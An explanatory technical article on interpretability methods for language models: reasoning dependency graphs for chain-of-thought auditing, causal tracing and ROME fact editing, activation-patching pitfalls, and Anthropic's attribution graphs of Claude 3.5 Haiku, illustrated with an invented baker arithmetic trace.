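# Representing model reasoning as causal dependency graphs for auditing and debugging

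## What a reasoning graph is and what its arrows mean

A reasoning graph is a diagram of the reasoning behind a language model's answer. Its points stand for pieces of that reasoning, and its arrows show which pieces depend on which. Researchers draw these graphs because many current models write a long text before their final answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, in which they plan, calculate, check results and retract some of them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 traces that a mid-sized model wrote for hard mathematics problems, and the traces averaged 144 sentences. An error in one sentence can spoil the sentences that build on it and leave the others sound, but plain text doesn't mark which sentences build on the error.

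Published reasoning graphs differ in what their arrows mean. An arrow may record a reader's judgement that one step justifies another, the result of an experiment on the model, or a calculation on the model's internal activity. The same answer can therefore have three different graphs, and an auditor who confuses one kind with another may look for an error in the wrong place.

### How a model writes a trace

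A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a text of n tokens as a product:

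P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Those tokens include the user's question and the model's own earlier sentences.

Such a model is usually a transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. Inside a layer, attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions, with a weight for each position, and a feedforward block then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. The model thus does a good deal of computation for each token, and this computation affects the trace only through the token it produces.

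### Nodes, edges and loops

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that connect them. In a dependency graph the edges are arrows, and an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. In a spreadsheet, for example, the cell that holds a total depends on the cells it adds up, so when one of them changes, the total and everything that depends on it must be recalculated. A graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) when its edges are arrows and no path of arrows leads back to its starting node. The nodes of a DAG can be arranged in a line so that every arrow points forwards.

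For a trace, that line is the order in which the steps were written. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) points out that a loop would make some step depend on a later one, which is impossible for a model that can use only the question and the text so far. *ReasoningFlow* (2025), a scheme for annotating traces, likewise assumes that every edge runs from an earlier node to a later one. But the order only rules arrows out, because one step may follow another without using it. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what AI agents do, stores time as a property of each node and never as an edge.

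A DAG cannot loop back to an earlier node, so when a trace reads "wait, that was wrong", the revision has to become a new, later node, even though a human reader sees the reasoning go back. How the new node connects to the old one depends on what the arrows mean.

### One trace, three graphs

In an invented example, a model must work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 18 rolls. The model writes five steps and then the answer, 30.

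1. The baker has 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 18.
2. 4 × 12 = 46.
3. 46 − 18 = 28.
4. Wait, 4 × 12 is 48, not 46.
5. 48 − 18 = 30.

Step 2 is wrong. Step 3 subtracts correctly from a wrong number, step 4 corrects the product and step 5 repeats the subtraction.

**Support links.** A support link is an arrow that a human or model reader draws when they judge that one step justifies or uses another. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes instructions for a model to draw these links. A step depends on another if it "uses that step's conclusion as a premise". The model must list only direct dependencies, give each a confidence between 0 and 1, and leave out any below 0.3. By this rule, step 1 supports all the others, step 2 supports step 3, and step 4 supports step 5, which gives the answer. Steps 2 and 3 are a dead end because no path leads from them to the answer. No arrow joins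 step 2 to step 4 because the correction in step 4 rejects 46 instead of using it as a premise.

The graph changes with the definition of support. Liu, Zhang and Lei define the support of a step as a smallest set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, the step follows. Step 1 only restates the question, so it isn't part of any later step's support. Step 2 fits this definition poorly because it states a false product, which, on a strict reading, doesn't follow from any set of earlier steps.

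An **influence link** is an arrow based on an intervention, in which an experimenter deliberately changed or hid one step and measured a change in a later step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes shifting the numbers in a step by small random amounts, then cueing the model to answer immediately. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one step at a time from a finished trace, run the remaining text through the model, and record how far the probability of each later step falls. They then fit a linear model to these falls and use its coefficients as the strengths of the arrows.

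Suppose someone experiments on the baker's trace. Deleting step 1 changes almost nothing, because the question contains the same numbers, so the arrows from step 1 disappear. Rewriting step 2 as "4 × 12 = 48" and letting the model continue changes step 3 and makes step 4 unnecessary, so arrows run from step 2 to both. Deleting step 3 makes step 5 a little less likely, because step 5 copies step 3's layout. Deleting step 4 makes "48 − 18" much less likely. The new graph has a strong arrow from the error in step 2 to its correction in step 4, which the support graph lacks.

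Both graphs are correct because support and causal dependence are different relations. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Wang and colleagues note that a third party can check support by reading two pieces of text, but testing causal dependence requires removing or altering the source and rerunning the system. Having a language model read the trace is a poor substitute for that experiment. When Wei and colleagues asked models to rank earlier steps by importance, the rankings matched measured influence less well than rankings from interventions did.

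An **internal link** is an arrow between components inside the network, computed for one output token. The nodes are often features, which are directions or units in the network's activity that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which lead from the prompt through features to an output token. It traces these paths in a "replacement model", which replaces parts of the original network with more interpretable components that approximate them. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for producing such graphs, computes the effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output.

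For the baker's trace, such a graph might explain the token "30" in step 5. Its nodes could include the tokens "48" and "18", a feature for subtraction, and a feature for numbers that end in 8. Step 4 as a whole would have no node, and explaining the "48" in step 4 would require a separate graph. The graph might also contain a path from "4" and "12" in the question to "30" that bypasses the written correction. Such a path would indicate an unwritten step, an inference or influence that shaped the answer but does not appear in the trace. The other two graphs cannot represent an unwritten step because their only nodes are steps of the trace.

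### Direct and total effects

Experiments on a trace can measure two different quantities, and the choice decides which arrows appear. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference it makes when everything else, aspirin included, follows as it normally would:

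P(Yₓ = y) − P(Yₓ* = y)

Here Yₓ is the outcome when an experimenter sets the drug to level x, and x* is the level for comparison. For the direct effect the experimenter also fixes the aspirin at some level z, which blocks the route through it:

P(Yₓz = y) − P(Yₓ*z = y)

If we replace step 4 in the baker's trace with "that looks right" and let the model continue, the answer would probably be 28, so step 4 has a large total effect on it. If we instead hide step 4 but leave step 5 unchanged, the model can copy 30 from step 5, so the direct effect of step 4 on the answer is close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues use both approaches. They resample everything after a sentence to measure its total effect, and they block attention to a sentence while keeping the later text to estimate its direct effect. Total effects suit an auditor who asks whether a correction mattered, but they are less convenient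 for a graph because each step then gets an arrow to everything it influenced, even through several intermediate steps.

Direct effects depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has a direct effect only if the experimenter holds the aspirin dose above zero. Similarly, an arrow measured on one finished trace holds for that trace, but the model might have written a different one with different dependencies. Wei and colleagues call this level of analysis local causality.

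### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Wang and colleagues stress that a reasoning trace is model output, not an observation of the computation. A support graph can therefore describe a text accurately but give a poor account of the model that wrote it. For example, the model may cite a passage it did not use.

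Liu, Zhang and Lei turn the comparison between support and influence into a number. They take all the information that the model's predictions draw from earlier steps, D, and split it:

D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ is the part that comes from each step's support, D₁ is the part that the other earlier steps add, and the share D₁/D measures unfaithfulness. In the experiments, unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but its relation to whether the answer was right was weak or inconsistent, so a high score does not reliably indicate a wrong answer. The score may also count influences that a reader can see. For example, the words "not 46" show that the baker's step 4 depends on step 2, even though step 2 is outside step 4's support.

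### Why auditors want a graph

One use of the graph is to trace a wrong answer back to its source. If the baker's trace had stopped at step 3, the answer would have been 28, even though the subtraction in that step is correct. Following the arrow back from step 3 to step 2 leads to the mistake. *HPFA* (2026), a method for analysing failures, defines the root cause as the earliest step that, if replaced, can let the model reach the right outcome. A later step might also be repairable, but under this definition its fault is a consequence of the earlier one.

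People and models easily stop too soon when tracing a failure back to its cause. *AgentTrace* (2026) gives the example of several AI agents writing a program. The third step contains a faulty comparison, a reviewing agent approves the code in the fourth, and the tests fail with a syntax error in the fifth. A language model picked the fifth step, where the error appeared, as the root cause.

The graph can also be followed forward from an error to find the later steps that depend on it. In the baker's support graph, the only arrow out of step 2 leads to step 3, so the answer still holds. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes more generally that without backtracking, every later step inherits an error, but a model that can correct itself may reach a right answer after a wrong step. The answer can also be right when an error is never corrected. In one trace from *Correct Answers, Invalid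 Traces* (2026), the model gives a quantity the value 17 where the problem makes it 0, but never uses it again. It also multiplies a second wrong input by zero, so the final answer of 0 is still correct. Checking only the final answer would miss both errors.

Users of reasoning models describe the same needs. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, who worked through a trace containing errors. Four reported that they could not trace premises to conclusions when the trace contained corrections, branches or revisions of earlier statements. The researchers concluded that a tool should let people move from a step back to its premises and forward to the conclusions that rest on it. This small survey can show that some experienced users want such help, but experiments are needed to test whether a graph provides it.

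### What to ask of a graph

The meaning of a reasoning graph's arrows determines which mistakes the graph can expose, so it is the first thing to establish, followed by how the graph's makers checked it. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, treat the graph as a model output that may itself omit steps, connect the wrong ones or contain shortcuts past a step that matters. They compared graphs by nine models with reference graphs for questions that require several facts. When the researchers supplied the steps and their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.99 out of 1 for drawing the arrows. When the models had to build the whole graph from the question and its source paragraphs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the reference dependencies, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B recovered 34%.

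How a method handles loops, revisions and unwritten steps also affects what an auditor can find. When a model corrects itself, for example, the method may give the correction its own arrow, leave the abandoned branch as a dead end, or delete that branch.

A useful graph should also help people find more errors and identify the step that contains each one, which researchers call localization. It should do so without causing false alarms on correct traces or over-trust, where people follow the model when it is wrong. Good results on these measures don't establish that the graph is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing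 about how the model reached those answers.

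## Causal tracing of a recalled fact

Researchers traced internal links for single facts before they did so for reasoning. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of a model matter when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, corrupts the model's input and then restores the computation one piece at a time to see which pieces bring the answer back. It is a form of activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another.

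### Three runs and two effects

Causal tracing examines a model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer, so a prompt of T tokens in a model with L layers produces a T × L grid of them. Meng and colleagues run the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written, and the experimenters save every hidden state.
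2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token representations, so the model loses much of the information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but force one hidden state back to its saved value. The model then computes everything after that state as usual.

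If P₁(o), P₂(o) and P₃(o) are the probabilities of the correct answer o in these three runs, the total effect (TE) of the corruption and the indirect effect (IE) of the restored state are:

TE = P₁(o) − P₂(o)

IE = P₃(o) − P₂(o)

The indirect effect is the part of an effect that passes through one intermediate variable. In Pearl's drug example, it corresponds to giving an untreated patient the aspirin that a treated patient would have taken.

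*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives real values for the first two runs on a similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. The remaining numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose restoring one middle-layer state at the end of "Needle" raises the probability to 0.600. The indirect effect of that state is then 0.599, or 65% of the total. If restoring a state at "is" gives only 0.003, its indirect effect is 0.002. Repeating the third run for every cell of the grid produces a heat map of indirect effects.

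The values in a heat map don't add up to the total effect. If the same information passes through layers 14, 15 and 16 at one token, restoring any of the three states can bring the answer back, so adding their values would count that information more than once.

### Where the fact appeared

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states had a large effect at two sites. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model reads its prediction from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15. (An appendix to the same paper gives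 a smaller rise there, to 15.0%, or about 6.5 points.)

They then restored the outputs of feedforward blocks and attention separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feedforward blocks had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They also restored a state while freezing the later feedforward blocks at that token in their corrupted condition. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. It therefore seems that information in the low layers can help the answer only after the middle feedforward blocks process it.

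From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer feedforward blocks take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Some prompts did not fit the average pattern. The decisive token for naming the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" was "Windows", and the word "Electric" did not matter for recalling the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

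### What kind of graph this is

Meng and colleagues call the grid of hidden states a causal graph. Its arrows come from the architecture of the model. For token i and layer l,

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the hidden state, and a and m are what attention and the feedforward block add. Every arrow leads to a later layer, and none leads back to an earlier token, so the graph is a DAG.

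Causal tracing measures the importance of nodes in a graph whose possible arrows are all known in advance, whereas in most graphs of reasoning, finding the arrows is the hard part. A heat map can mark two nodes as important without showing that one passes anything to the other. The freezing experiment comes closer to testing an arrow, because it blocks some routes out of a restored state and leaves others open. The nodes also have no labels, so a high value at layer 15 shows that restoring that state helps the model output "Seattle", but not whether the state represents the city, the building or something else.

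### Tracing and editing

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change what the model recalls. To test this, Meng and colleagues built ROME, an editing method that treats one matrix in a feedforward block as a lookup table. It finds the key that corresponds to the subject and changes the matrix so that this key returns a new value. The edited model might then place the Space Needle in Paris. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the last subject token. They carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at layer 18, within the range that tracing had highlighted.

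Hase and colleagues checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at nine different layers, and compared each edit's success with the fact's tracing effect at that layer. They measured success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers, so facts that traced strongly to a layer were generally no easier to edit there.

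They also fitted regressions to predict edit success. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. This may partly be a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little for the tracing effect to explain. But the result also held when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on whether the edit spared similar subjects. It held for other aims too, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where tracing added at most 3.2% to the explained variance.

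Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, support this with a different test. They searched for the best edit at a given location and found that the best edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model.

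Causal tracing can still be defended as a way to find where a model carries factual information while it processes a prompt. Hase and colleagues accept that it shows this, and they credit it with revealing the role of the last subject token. They object to using it to choose which layer to edit.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer a stronger defence of localization, though not of causal tracing. They agree that methods which measure only the effect on the output often guide edits no better than changing the whole model, so they looked for the stage at which the model retrieves a fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. Edits to the feedforward blocks in those layers held up better than edits guided by the effect on the output when the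 researchers rephrased the question as multiple choice or retrained the model on some of the old facts.

The mismatch also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream.

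### How the corruption changes the map

A heat map also depends on how the experimenter damages the prompt. Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and found similar patterns, provided the noise was strong enough. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL, the peak around layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, and with replacement it no longer stood out.

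Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally give "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. When replacement swapped the names, these heads worked as before, with the names' roles exchanged. When noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so noise had disturbed the mechanism as well as removed information. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates peaks, since replacement gave the sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks.

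Restoring several layers together also inflates the peaks. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layer identified also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring where models hold facts, traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. A single map is therefore unreliable evidence of which layer holds a fact.

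The direction of patching also determines what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes restoring clean activity in a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to bring back the behaviour, from inserting corrupted activity into a clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. If two components each carry the fact independently, causal tracing would mark both as important because restoring either one brings back the answer, but the opposite experiment would mark neither because corrupting only one changes nothing.

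### Compensation by other components

Disabling a component can also understate its importance because later components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model and recorded how much each later layer then contributed directly to the predicted token. When they replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the predicted token's score, lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss when the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest. A graph that draws an arrow only when disabling a component changes the answer could miss a layer that contributes heavily to the answer in the intact model.

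McGrath and colleagues described this as self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no repair takes place. In their account, some components oppose the main signal all the time, and their opposition shrinks when the signal does. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by changing the signal in one or two key neurons gradually. They wrote the contribution of another component r to the correct verdict as

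E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the key neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the opposite signal. With invented values own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 at λ = 0. An experimenter who compared only these two conditions would think that the component had stepped in to help, although it followed the same rule throughout.

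Of the 81 components that the key neurons could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the response at values in between. The evidence covers one task and one output token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights already pointed to words about truth or falsehood. The share of opposing components may therefore differ elsewhere. If the account is right, compensation is predictable, and researchers could correct for it by varying a signal in steps instead of only switching it off.

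### From one fact to several steps

Recalling where the Space Needle is takes one prediction, while a reasoning trace takes hundreds or thousands. Recent work applies patching to reasoning. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) inserts corrupted states into a clean run to study how training on written reasoning shapes a transformer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) extends patching to models that reason through hidden steps instead of text, and *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find attention heads involved in deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning.

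In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched across a whole written chain of thought. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 arithmetic word problems, once with an example that reasoned step by step and once with an example that gave only the answer. They then copied each attention head's output at each token of the written reasoning into the answer-only run, just after "The answer is". No single head moved the output meaningfully towards the result of the reasoning run, but a combined set of heads did. Activity copied from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction.

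Dura and colleagues also switched off the selected heads while the model reasoned. The number of problems it solved fell from 21 of 32 to none, compared with 12 when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But in another control, switching off heads selected by their response to random activity left as few as 4 correct, so some of the damage may come from heads that are simply easy to disrupt. Switching off the heads from the main experiment also reduced accuracy on bare sums with no reasoning, from 11 correct to 3, so these heads seem to support calculation and answer format as well as reasoning.

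This goes beyond single facts in the input, since the patched activity comes from many tokens of a written solution. The output is still one token, the first of the final answer, and the result is a set of important heads without arrows between steps. Dura and colleagues group the tokens by part of speech, such as verbs and numbers, so the map doesn't keep the steps separate. Patching is also slow, taking about 30 seconds on one graphics card to cover every head at one token. At 20 tokens a sentence, a trace of 144 sentences would take about a day, even with this small model.

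An experimenter could still use patching to test whether the model took "30" in the baker's trace only from the written correction. They would corrupt the "4" and "12" in the question and leave the written steps unchanged. If the probability of "30" fell, the model would be using the question's numbers by some route other than the written "48", and restoring hidden states one at a time would show where that route runs. The resulting map would locate an unwritten step but not name it, whereas attribution graphs attempt to name such steps. Like those graphs, the map would have no node for the revision in step 4.

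## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic published the attribution-graph method of *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first identify the state as Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The graph for this prompt includes this unwritten step as a node labelled Texas.

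### Features in place of neurons

Much of a transformer's computation happens in the neurons of its feedforward blocks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which determines how much of a fixed vector it adds to the block's output. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the feedforward blocks with units that are easier to label. These units are the features in the graph. The approach extends a method from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda.

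In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the model's hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feedforward blocks at that layer and every later one. For layer l, with hidden state x(l), the feature activations a(l) are

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

where W_enc(l) is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's imitation of the block's output, ŷ(l), adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

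ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the real output, and a penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. To label a feature, the researchers read passages that activate it strongly and look at which output tokens the feature makes more or less likely.

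### A model rebuilt for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its feedforward blocks. It matches the original only roughly, because errors in early layers affect all later ones. The researchers tested this approach on an 18-layer model, smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prompts where that model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement model chose the same token as the original in 50% of cases.

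To study a particular prompt, they build a closer copy, the local replacement model, by making three changes.

1. They compute the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's imitation, and add it back. Each of these differences becomes an error node.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each position, and freeze those weights.
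3. They also freeze the factors by which the model rescales its hidden states, a step called normalization.

The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

Freezing attention patterns and normalization makes the effects of features simple to calculate, because the direct effect of one feature on another is then proportional to the first feature's activation. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. In the original model, a stronger feature might also change where the attention heads attend, so doubling its activation might not double its effect.

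### Computing and pruning the arrows

The graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. For an arrow from a source s to a target t, the strength is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every direct route from s to t, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

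Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activation 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, so its arrow has strength 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, a "Dallas" feature contributes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total input to "say Austin" is 3.6. If an experimenter halves the "Texas" activation, the graph predicts that this total will fall to 2.6.

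Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each arrow and divide it by the total of all the arrows into the same target. In the example, these absolute values add up to 4.2, so "Texas" has a share of 2.0/4.2, or 0.48. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If "Dallas" has a share of 0.6 in "Texas", and "say Austin" has a share of 0.5 in the output, the path from "Dallas" through both features has a strength of 0.6 × 0.48 × 0.5, or about 0.14. With the shares in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other is

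B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two arrows, A³ paths of three, and so on. The researchers keep the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. The default settings usually remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes. For example, in a prompt that asks for the acronym of an organisation with "Digital" in its name, three features respond to that word in different contexts. Only the initial "D" matters for this prompt, so the researchers combine the three into one supernode. They also tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods produced all the groups they needed.

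### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". A shortcut bypasses the intermediate step, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also holds for the original. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" itself led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

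They also swapped the intermediate step. They took the features for California from a prompt about Oakland, activated them on the Dallas prompt and inhibited the features for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

Some of these tests provide better evidence than others. The researchers hold features at their altered values through a range of layers, and within that range the direct effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes to the model's output. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. However, as *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges, the researchers usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. A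 strong enough change might also alter the answer regardless of what the features represent.

### Controls and automatic grouping

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the missing controls on a different model, Gemma-2-2B. They also automated the grouping with a program that tests each feature on four or five related prompts and classifies it by where it responds. On the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to detect the word "is". On the other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as" whenever "capital" was about to follow, so the program labelled it "Say (capital)".

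For the Dallas prompt, the program sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A human-made version of the same graph used 21 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo found that 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through grouped features in the automatic version, compared with 30% in the human-made one. A graph small enough to read at a glance may therefore omit most of the influence.

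They then tried to redirect the model from each of 49 other state capitals to Austin.

| Features changed | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Human-made groups for Texas, automatic groups for the other state | 38 |
| Features with the most influence, regardless of meaning | 6 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 |

The random features matched the labelled ones in number and layer, so neither number nor layer can explain the difference. This answers part of the objection that changing almost anything might change the answer, but success varied with the subject. When Birardi and Paulo allowed several strengths and combinations of groups for each pair, 72.8% of swaps between any two states worked, compared with only 18.9% of swaps between painters.

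In the inhibition tests, random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did in three of the four subjects, but they did not lead the model to the intended new answer. The loss of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that the inhibited features match their labels, while the switch to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence.

### One token at a time

An attribution graph cannot contain a loop because, as in causal tracing's grid of hidden states, no arrow leads back to an earlier layer or token. The model may still go back and forth between two ideas as it moves through the layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder without cross-layer features gave a graph in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly reinforced each other in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features, so its graph did not show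 this exchange. That graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model works if the exchange happens there.

Each graph explains a single output token because the calculation starts from that token and works backwards. In a reasoning trace, everything written before that token counts as the prompt, so a graph for "30" in the baker's step 5 could include features at any earlier position, such as those that respond to the correction in step 4. But the written "48" would enter the graph as a token with no arrows leading into it, even though the model produced it, so explaining why the model wrote "48" requires a separate graph.

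Analyzing a long trace with attribution graphs takes a great deal of work. Birardi and Paulo, citing a podcast discussion among researchers in the field, report that an experienced reader needs about two hours per graph. At one graph per sentence, a 144-sentence trace would take about 288 hours. The graphs also grow with the text. At 235 active features per token, a 2,000-token trace would have about 470,000 active features before pruning. An auditor would need some other way to find the few tokens worth explaining.

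Open tools have made the graphs easier to compute. Researchers can generate them for several open models with *circuit-tracer* or on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software for training the transcoders. Training one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics cards and about 4 terabytes of stored activity, compressed from 20. People still interpret the graphs largely by hand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a model that also takes images. They relied on human experts to find and label the final circuits because they consider human annotation more accurate.

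### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

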